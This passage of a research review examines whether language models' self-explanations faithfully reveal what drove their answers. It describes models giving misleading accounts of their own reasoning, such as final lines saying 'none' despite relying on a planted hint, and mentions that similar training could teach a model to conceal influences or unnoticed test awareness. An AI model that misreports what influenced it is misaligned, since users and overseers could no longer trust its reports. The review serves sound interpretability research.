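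To test whether any sensible explanation would have done as well, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family.

| Model family | Normalized gain, own explanations | Normalized gain, other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | **35.9%** | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | **35.0%** | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | **34.2%** | 31.2% |
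| Gemini 3 | **32.9%** | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | **30.2%** | 28.0% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations predicted its behavior better than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves, but other researchers dispute this. The advantage is small. As in Hong and Roth's study, about nine tenths of the benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation.

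For the Qwen 3 models, however, explanations written for the user consistently predicted behaviour better than the chain of thought that came before the answer. The chain of thought was over five times as long, which may have made the important points harder to find. Hong and Roth's ranking, which put chain of thought first, may therefore not apply to other tasks.

### Explanations that mislead

Explanations improve predictions on average, but some do harm. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, with most of the frontier models between 6% and 9%. The label is a little strong, because the definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation.

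In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not intervening. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to steer into the men. Anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

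Explanations were least useful on moral dilemmas, with a normalized gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on diabetes records. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%, meaning its explanations made predictions of its answers considerably worse. On the income-prediction task, explanations were more often misleading when a person's education or occupation changed than when their race, sex or age did, so the failures did not generally look like attempts to hide social bias.

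Some prediction errors occur because the model's answers vary between runs, rather than because of the explanation. The researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor would have reached a normalized gain of only 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, compared with the actual gain of 35.6%. Inconsistency therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

### When explanations add little

Self-explanations suit records with a dozen features, because a model can name the two or three that mattered and a predictor can check whether they have changed. Ordinary conversations are harder. Karvonen and colleagues tested self-explanations on the odd behaviours they had found in real chatbot conversations, such as Gemma's coding error. Five predictors, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, tried to predict the effects of edits to the prompt. Explanations by Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B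 did not help them, and neither had the tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference between the tasks may explain why their result was less favourable than Mayne and colleagues' result.

Token scores have a poor record too. *ALMANACS* (2023) tested two token-scoring methods, attention and integrated gradients, and two kinds of written explanation on two older language models. Averaged over all topics, predictions of the models' behavior were no better with any of the four than with no explanation.

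A flaw in the test can also make the gain from explanations small. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) showed language models a text classifier's labels for some examples, with or without explanations, and asked them to predict its labels for new texts. The classifier had mislabelled half of the new texts, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would have scored 50%. But predictors given only the task and label names scored over 70% on several datasets, which means they shared many of the classifier's mistakes. LIME scores, written rationales and descriptions of the classifier's internal concepts added little accuracy. A separate language model wrote the rationales, so they were not self-explanations.

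The researchers then tried to force the predictors to rely on explanations by replacing the label names with "Class_1", "Class_2" and so on, but this created a different shortcut. A dummy explanation that only revealed the real name of each class beat all the genuine concept explanations, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. A highlighted sentence that reveals the passage to a predictor could improve predictions in much the same way.

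In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reduce the first problem by testing only on questions where the model and the predictor disagree about the correct answer. A predictor that just solves the task will then mispredict the model's answer, which leaves more room for an explanation to help.

### People as predictors

Most of these studies use language models as predictors because people are slow and expensive. An earlier study by Hong and Roth, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), instead asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. The volunteers first saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and later also saw GPT-4's explanation. Language models wrote some of the follow-ups, while others changed the original question in a specific way, such as replacing "all"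 with "some".

The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with explanations. With about 700 predictions in each condition, that is about 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Seeing a question for a second time may have contributed to this rise, but it is still worrying, because people who become more confident while hardly becoming more accurate are more likely to act on a wrong prediction.

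The volunteers' notes show when explanations helped and when they did not. One explanation mentioned that American schools give free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and a volunteer used this to predict the model's answer to a question about who is guaranteed lunch. Another compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a volunteer to abandon a correct prediction on a follow-up question about police officers. Explanations also failed to help when the follow-up changed a condition they had not mentioned.

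In the same study, language models used as predictors gained far more from explanations, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Some of that gain may come from guessing more often, because they could decline to guess. On the questions the volunteers answered, the AI predictor agreed with them only about 60% of the time, while random yes/no guesses would agree half the time. A gain measured with an AI predictor is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help a person.

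Token scores may not help people much more. They gave the graduate students in Yin and Neubig's test only a small benefit, although that test used a different task.

### Prediction is not the same as faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues treat simulatability as a measure of faithfulness. They argue that a faithful explanation reveals the model's criteria for a decision, so it should help an observer predict related decisions. Hong and Roth are more cautious. In the study with volunteers, they point out that an explanation can improve predictions without describing the model's decision process. In that case, simulatability measures one form of what Sun calls utility.

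An unfaithful explanation can still help people predict a model's answers if the factor it names is correlated with the real cause. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease using only chest pain but explains its answers by the patient's age. If older patients in the data usually have more chest pain, someone who believes the explanation will often predict the diagnosis correctly. Changing age alone would expose the error, which is a good reason to test explanations with small edits. If both features change together, the false explanation can still lead to correct predictions.

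A faithful explanation can also fail to help the reader predict what the model will do. Deleting "Arthur" from the passage about the engine would very probably make the answer "Arthur Woolf" less likely, so the token's high score may be accurate, but it doesn't help anyone predict the answer to another question. The score might do better in a test with small edits, such as changing the engineer's first name, but Mayne and colleagues did not include token scores. The evidence that self-explanations predict behaviour well therefore comes from a different kind of test from the evidence comparing them with token scores.

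Which explanation predicts better can depend on the choice of second input. When Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of shows, a faithful explanation would have mentioned that the show came first. That would help a predictor if the next prompt reordered the list, but not if it kept the order and asked for a poem instead of a story. A fair test has to change both the factors each explanation lists as important and factors it leaves out.

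## Training models to report what influenced them

Researchers can test whether a piece of information changed a model's answer by running the model again without it, and they can use the result as training data. For example, if repeated runs show that a user's suggestion changed an answer, researchers can train the model to report this. Other methods use token-importance scores to guide the explanation or to choose which explanations the model should imitate.

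### CREDIT: correcting one line of the response

Zhou and colleagues, who asked eleven frontier models to end each answer with a line naming the information it depended on, also built a method for training models to write that line correctly. The method, CREDIT, has four steps:

1. **Generate.** The model receives a question and a piece of information that points to a particular answer. This can be a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a search result or another AI's answer. The model reasons, answers and writes the final line.
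2. **Measure.** The model answers the same question four times without the information. The software labels the information influential or non-influential by the same rule as in the test of frontier models, and drops unclear cases.
3. **Relabel.** The software replaces the final line and nothing else. If the information was influential, the new line names it and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". If not, the new line says "none".
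4. **Fine-tune.** The model trains on the corrected responses, with at most two non-influential examples for each influential one.

The training examples keep the model's original reasoning and answer, even when the answer is wrong, so the model learns to report an influence but not to resist it. No hand labeling is needed. The same four answers to a bare question are reused for every kind of information attached to that question, so they don't have to be generated again. Qwen3-8B was trained on about 27,500 examples.

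The table shows the results for user suggestions on 105 trivia questions that were not in the training data. A balanced accuracy of 0.50 is no better than chance.

| Model | Balanced accuracy before | After | Influential suggestions left out, after | Non-influential suggestions credited, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | **0.90** | 6% | 14% |
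| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 7% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 19% | 12% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B left out every influential suggestion. Two more training runs with different random seeds reached 0.87 and 0.90.

On the 1,708 questions that the frontier models had answered, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.79, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.5, the best frontier model. Qwen3-8B credited the user in 68% of the cases where the user's suggestion had changed its answer, and in 10% of the others. When it credited the user, the suggestion had changed its answer about seven times in ten, compared with about one in six for GPT-5.5. This is partly because suggestions change Qwen3-8B's answers much more often than GPT-5.5's.

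### What the training needed

Several comparisons with Qwen3-8B show that the measured labels were essential. When Zhou and colleagues replaced each training example's final line with one from another example chosen at random, balanced accuracy was 0.50. Stricter instructions without training barely helped.

Another version put the correction in the reasoning instead of the final line. The trained model then acknowledged suggestions in its reasoning with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but the balanced accuracy of its final line stayed at 0.50. A model can therefore write in its reasoning that a suggestion is shaping its answer and then tell the user that it relied on nothing.

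Training on only the answer and the final line, without the reasoning, worked at least as well as training on the whole response (0.88). Training on the final line alone failed because the model wrote no answer in 109 of 120 responses. Labels based on one extra run instead of four still gave 0.83.

A rule that needs no training, crediting the user whenever the answer matches the suggestion, reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.76 to 0.89 on the same test, depending on the model and the set of questions. It works because models rarely give the suggested wrong answer without the suggestion. But users can already see whether an answer matches, and the rule doesn't help them judge whether the model would have given it anyway. On matching answers the rule always credits the user, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50 by definition. On those answers, CREDIT raised balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.77 for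 Qwen3-8B and from 0.68 to 0.82 for Qwen3-14B.

### Information from other sources

A model might learn to report the influence of users' suggestions without learning anything about influence in general. The table compares Qwen3-8B before training, after training on suggestions alone, and after the full CREDIT training.

| Source of the information | Before | Suggestions only | CREDIT | Part of CREDIT's training? |
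|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 0.49 | 0.82 | **0.86** | Yes |
| Search result | 0.72 | 0.53 | **0.84** | Yes |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | **0.81** | Yes |
| "Verified answer" tag before the question | 0.51 | 0.53 | **0.75** | No |
| User who claims to be a professor | 0.68 | 0.68 | **0.79** | No |
| Note in the system prompt | 0.62 | 0.50 | **0.63** | No |

Training on suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting search results, because it had learned to name either the user's suggestion or nothing. The broader training carried over to the tag and the professor, although the gains shrank to 0.04 and 0.08 when Zhou and colleagues reworded the information. It also carried over to another benchmark's longer passages, which argue for wrong answers to science questions. The untrained model credited those passages 98% of the time when they affected its answer and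 65% of the time when they didn't. After training, it credited them 86% to 92% of the time when they affected its answer and 21% to 38% of the time when they didn't, depending on the run.

Even after training, the model rarely reported the influence of the system prompt. When the system prompt contained a plain note stating a wrong answer, the model gave the correct answer only 1% of the time, yet it credited the note in just 2% of the cases where the note influenced its answer. This matters because chatbot users usually can't see the system prompt.

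The trained model also had trouble when two pieces of information pointed to different answers. Its balanced accuracy was 0.75, up from 0.64 before training. When the influential piece was another AI's answer, both Qwen models named it less than a tenth of the time.

### The remaining errors

Across six kinds of information, the trained Qwen3-8B was wrong about what influenced its answers in 339 of 2,121 cases. Annotators examined 50 cases where it left out an influence and 50 where it credited one falsely. In 48 of the 50 false credits, the model would have given the same answer anyway. For example, it correctly answered that a game of Monopoly has 32 houses in all four runs without a suggestion from the user. When the user suggested 32, it reported that it would not have given that answer otherwise.

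In 32 of the omissions, the model presented a borrowed answer as its own knowledge. Asked which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*, it answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times. When a user suggested J.R. Ewing, it switched to that answer and wrote that it had relied on nothing.

Some final lines contradict the reasoning above them. In one response, the model reasoned that Ramón Mercader must have assassinated Fidel Castro because that was the answer in the "verified answer" tag, and noted that it was relying on the tag, but its final line was "none". Among responses whose reasoning contained a draft of the final line, the draft and the final line disagreed in 2% before training and 26% after. CREDIT corrects only the final line, which may be why these disagreements became more common.

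The model was also still about as easy to sway after training. On a separate set of 500 questions, wrong suggestions led it to change 19% of its correct answers to wrong ones before training and 18% after. Zhou and colleagues warn that the same labels could train a model to hide what influenced it.

### Predicting what happens without a hint

CREDIT models state what an answer depended on. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on a more detailed version of this task in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They added a line such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice exam questions and recorded Qwen3-8B's answers with and without it. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer, and what the new answer would be. They chose the prompts so that the hint changed the answer in roughly half the cases.

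They also trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to make the same predictions about Qwen3-8B. In the table, an exact match means both parts of the prediction were right, and the F1 score measures only the yes/no part. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model making the prediction | Exact match | Will the answer change? (F1) | What will the answer be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | **83.4** | **87.0** | **90.6** |
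| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 | 44.4 | 35.3 |

The untrained Qwen3-8B predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. It correctly predicted the answer in 96% of cases where the hint made no difference, but in only 10% of cases where it did.

However, a single type of hint is a narrow test. Karvonen and colleagues cite Hase and Potts, whose training method improved explanations by 35 percentage points with planted hints but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

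### Training on edits to real conversations

To get broader training data, Karvonen and colleagues used the thousands of prompt edits that their CHIVE pipeline had already tested. They added a follow-up question to the model's own conversation, such as whether it would still misstate the range of randomNum if the parameters had different names. They trained the model to answer "yes" or "no", using the measured effect of each edit to determine the correct answer.

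They trained two models this way, each on roughly 40,000 such questions. Claude Opus had investigated Qwen3-8B, so Qwen3-8B could have been learning from a stronger model. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B had investigated itself, which rules out that possibility in its case.

The training data did not target planted hints, but both models improved at judging their effect. In one test, a user described a personal conflict and added an opinion about who was to blame. In another, an exam question came with a cue such as a professor's supposed answer. The table shows how often each model said that removing the opinion or cue would change the answer, separately for cases where it would and cases where it wouldn't. Opus 4.8 read the same conversations for comparison.

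| Model making the prediction | Opinion mattered | Opinion didn't matter | Exam cue mattered | Exam cue didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

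Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always predicted that its answer would change, and Qwen3.5-397B almost never did. Training improved both models' predictions, although Qwen3.5-397B still predicted no change far too often.

The models also improved on new CHIVE investigations, including some based on conversations from an automated tool that probes models for risky behaviour. After training, both scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8, a strong outside reader, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a larger set that included cases with vaguer causes, they outscored Opus by 0.015 and 0.033.

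### Why free-text explanations improved less

Yes/no predictions help only users who already suspect a cause, and those users could test it by running the edit themselves. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the models to write full explanations. Each training example was a report that described the behaviour and listed its causes, the edits that supported each one, and the rejected hypotheses.

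After training, Qwen3.5-397B's explanations correctly indicated whether a planted hint had influenced the answer in 68% of cases, up from 59%. Opus 4.8 was right in 64%. Qwen3-8B did not improve. On the posts about personal conflicts, it almost never mentioned the user's opinion before training. Afterwards, it credited the opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion mattered and 82% of cases where it didn't, so its explanations still revealed almost nothing about the opinion's effect.

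For new investigations, the researchers gave the explanations to other models and asked those models to predict the effects of edits. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. A strong predictor already does well from the conversation alone, and these explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The training reports also quote measured rates, such as how often an error occurred after a name change, so a model that learns to imitate them may quote rates for experiments that nobody has run.

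Encouragingly, when a single unambiguous trigger, such as a particular phrase, had caused the behaviour, all the trained models mentioned it more often than before training. But the same pipeline produced both the training data and this test, so Karvonen and colleagues treat the result as preliminary. The more useful part of a trained explanation may be the edits it proposes, since a user can try them.

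### Steering the explanation with a token map

A token map can also guide an explanation without any training. In *Faithful Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) used counterfactual tests to show that models' explanations often fail to reflect the evidence behind their answers. Their method computes a token map for the answer and uses it to adjust the model's attention while the model writes the explanation. They report significant improvements in faithfulness across several models, benchmarks and prompts.

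For the film review, such a method could make the model draw more on "dull" and "boring" as it explains the label. The method needs access to the model's internal values, so it doesn't work with a service that returns only text. And if the map gives a high score to the wrong word, the method will steer the explanation towards that word.

### Training the answer and the explanation to use the same words

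Admoni and colleagues use token scores to choose training examples. Their measure resembles CC-SHAP but computes scores faster, using LIME with 500 altered inputs and a version of integrated gradients with 25 steps. The faster scoring let them build the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank, which contains more than 85,000 answers by two Llama models to multiple-choice questions, with about 428,000 explanations.

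For each question, they did the following:

1. They computed a score for every input token's contribution to the answer.
2. They had the model write five explanations and scored the input tokens again for each one.
3. They ranked the explanations by the Spearman correlation between their scores and the answer's scores.
4. They trained the model to prefer the highest-ranked explanation to the lowest-ranked one.

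On a set of common-sense questions, this training raised the average correlation between LIME scores for Llama-3.1-8B's answers and explanations from 0.18 to 0.21, a relative gain of 13%. The average for the worst of the five explanations rose from 0.05 to 0.08, a gain of 57%. Even after training, though, the answer and the explanation drew on largely different words. With Qwen2.5-7B, the worst explanation's correlation rose only from 0.1083 to 0.1087.

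Training required bad explanations as well as good ones. When Admoni and colleagues trained the model only to imitate the highest-ranked explanations, the average correlation fell to 0.11. Training on pairs also raised the average correlation by 10% to 14% on sets of questions that the model hadn't trained on. Accuracy on the questions changed little.

The gains largely disappeared when the researchers tested the model with a scoring method other than the one used in training. Training with LIME barely improved the correlation measured with integrated gradients, and vice versa. The researchers conclude that the two methods capture different kinds of importance.

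Another of their results suggests a less flattering explanation. When LIME and integrated gradients ranked the same five explanations for 10,880 questions, they picked the same best explanation only about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five items would agree just as often. At least one method's ranking may therefore be mostly noise, and the model would have been learning to match that noise. Anyone who trains on token scores should first use removal tests to check that the scores identify words the answer depends on.

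Even a perfect correlation would not show that the explanation is true, a limitation the measure shares with CC-SHAP.

### The dispute over privileged access

Training could improve explanations in two ways. A model may learn general facts about its own behaviour, for example that it often gives in to users on trivia. Or it may learn to use privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks. Researchers test for privileged access by training a second model on the same data to predict the first model's behaviour. If the first model still predicts its own behaviour better, it probably has an advantage that the data didn't supply.

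The hint experiment by Li and colleagues is the strongest evidence for privileged access, because Qwen3-8B predicted its own answers far better than Llama-3.1-8B did after the same training. They found similar advantages in two tasks about a model's internal activations. Llama-3.1-8B learned to describe its own activations better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did. But in those tasks, the researchers fed activations directly into the model that wrote the description, and a different model first has to learn to interpret them. A close relative, Llama-3-8B, did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B, so the advantage there may come from having similar internal representations.

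Karvonen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their prompt edits and found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 questions about Qwen3-8B, then did the same with questions about the Llama model. In both cases, the other model predicted the effects of new edits as well as the model itself did.

They don't know why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues, who used essentially the same pair of models. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a model needs more data on a broad task before a small private advantage can show. The difference may also come from the tasks. A model can predict its answer without a hint by answering the question as if the hint weren't there, and Qwen3-8B is better than Llama at giving Qwen's answers. But to predict the effect of an edit to a long prompt,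 it would have to work out how a whole response would change, then reply with a single word.

It is debatable whether a model that predicts itself this way is introspecting. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that it isn't, at least in the strong sense of the word. They accept that simulating its own answer gives a model an advantage over outsiders, but they argue that introspection also requires the model to represent facts about its own internal states, such as that it was guessing.

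Singh and colleagues also show how easily researchers can mistake other abilities for introspection. In an earlier study, another team sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some examples, and asked it to sort new sentences. The model did well, which looked like knowledge of its activations. But Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did as well or better using only the embeddings of the input words. When they based the groups on an arbitrary pattern in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, Llama-3.1-8B did little better than always choosing the more common group.

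In a second type of experiment, researchers ask models whether someone has tampered with their activations. Anthropic's Claude models had some success at this. Singh and colleagues added prompts that pushed the model towards a concept through ordinary text, without tampering. Four open-weight models often reported tampering anyway, even after instructions that explained the difference. The models may have detected something unusual without identifying what it was.

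These experiments don't directly contradict the hint result, because their models had no special training and the tasks were different. But the hint result comes from a comparison with only one other model, and a stronger one might have done better. Mayne and colleagues found only a small advantage for a model's own explanations.

### Accurate reports without introspection

The reports that CREDIT produces are claims about behaviour, so they can be accurate without introspection. Zhou and colleagues checked how well an observer could predict influence without these reports. For answers that matched the suggestion, a classifier given only the question and the suggested answer scored 0.78 at separating influential from non-influential cases, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the trained model's final line raised the score to 0.87. But when the classifier was also given whether the suggestion was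 correct, it scored 0.91, and the final line added only 0.03. Much of the information in that line may therefore be about whether the model was likely to know the answer.

How a model arrives at a report about itself matters little when people can check the report, but it matters more when no clean test exists, as when developers want to know whether the model silently recognised that they were testing it. A model trained on prompt edits might answer confidently, but its good record on other questions could come entirely from predicting its behaviour the way an outsider would. Its answer would then be about as reliable as that of another capable model that had read the same conversation.
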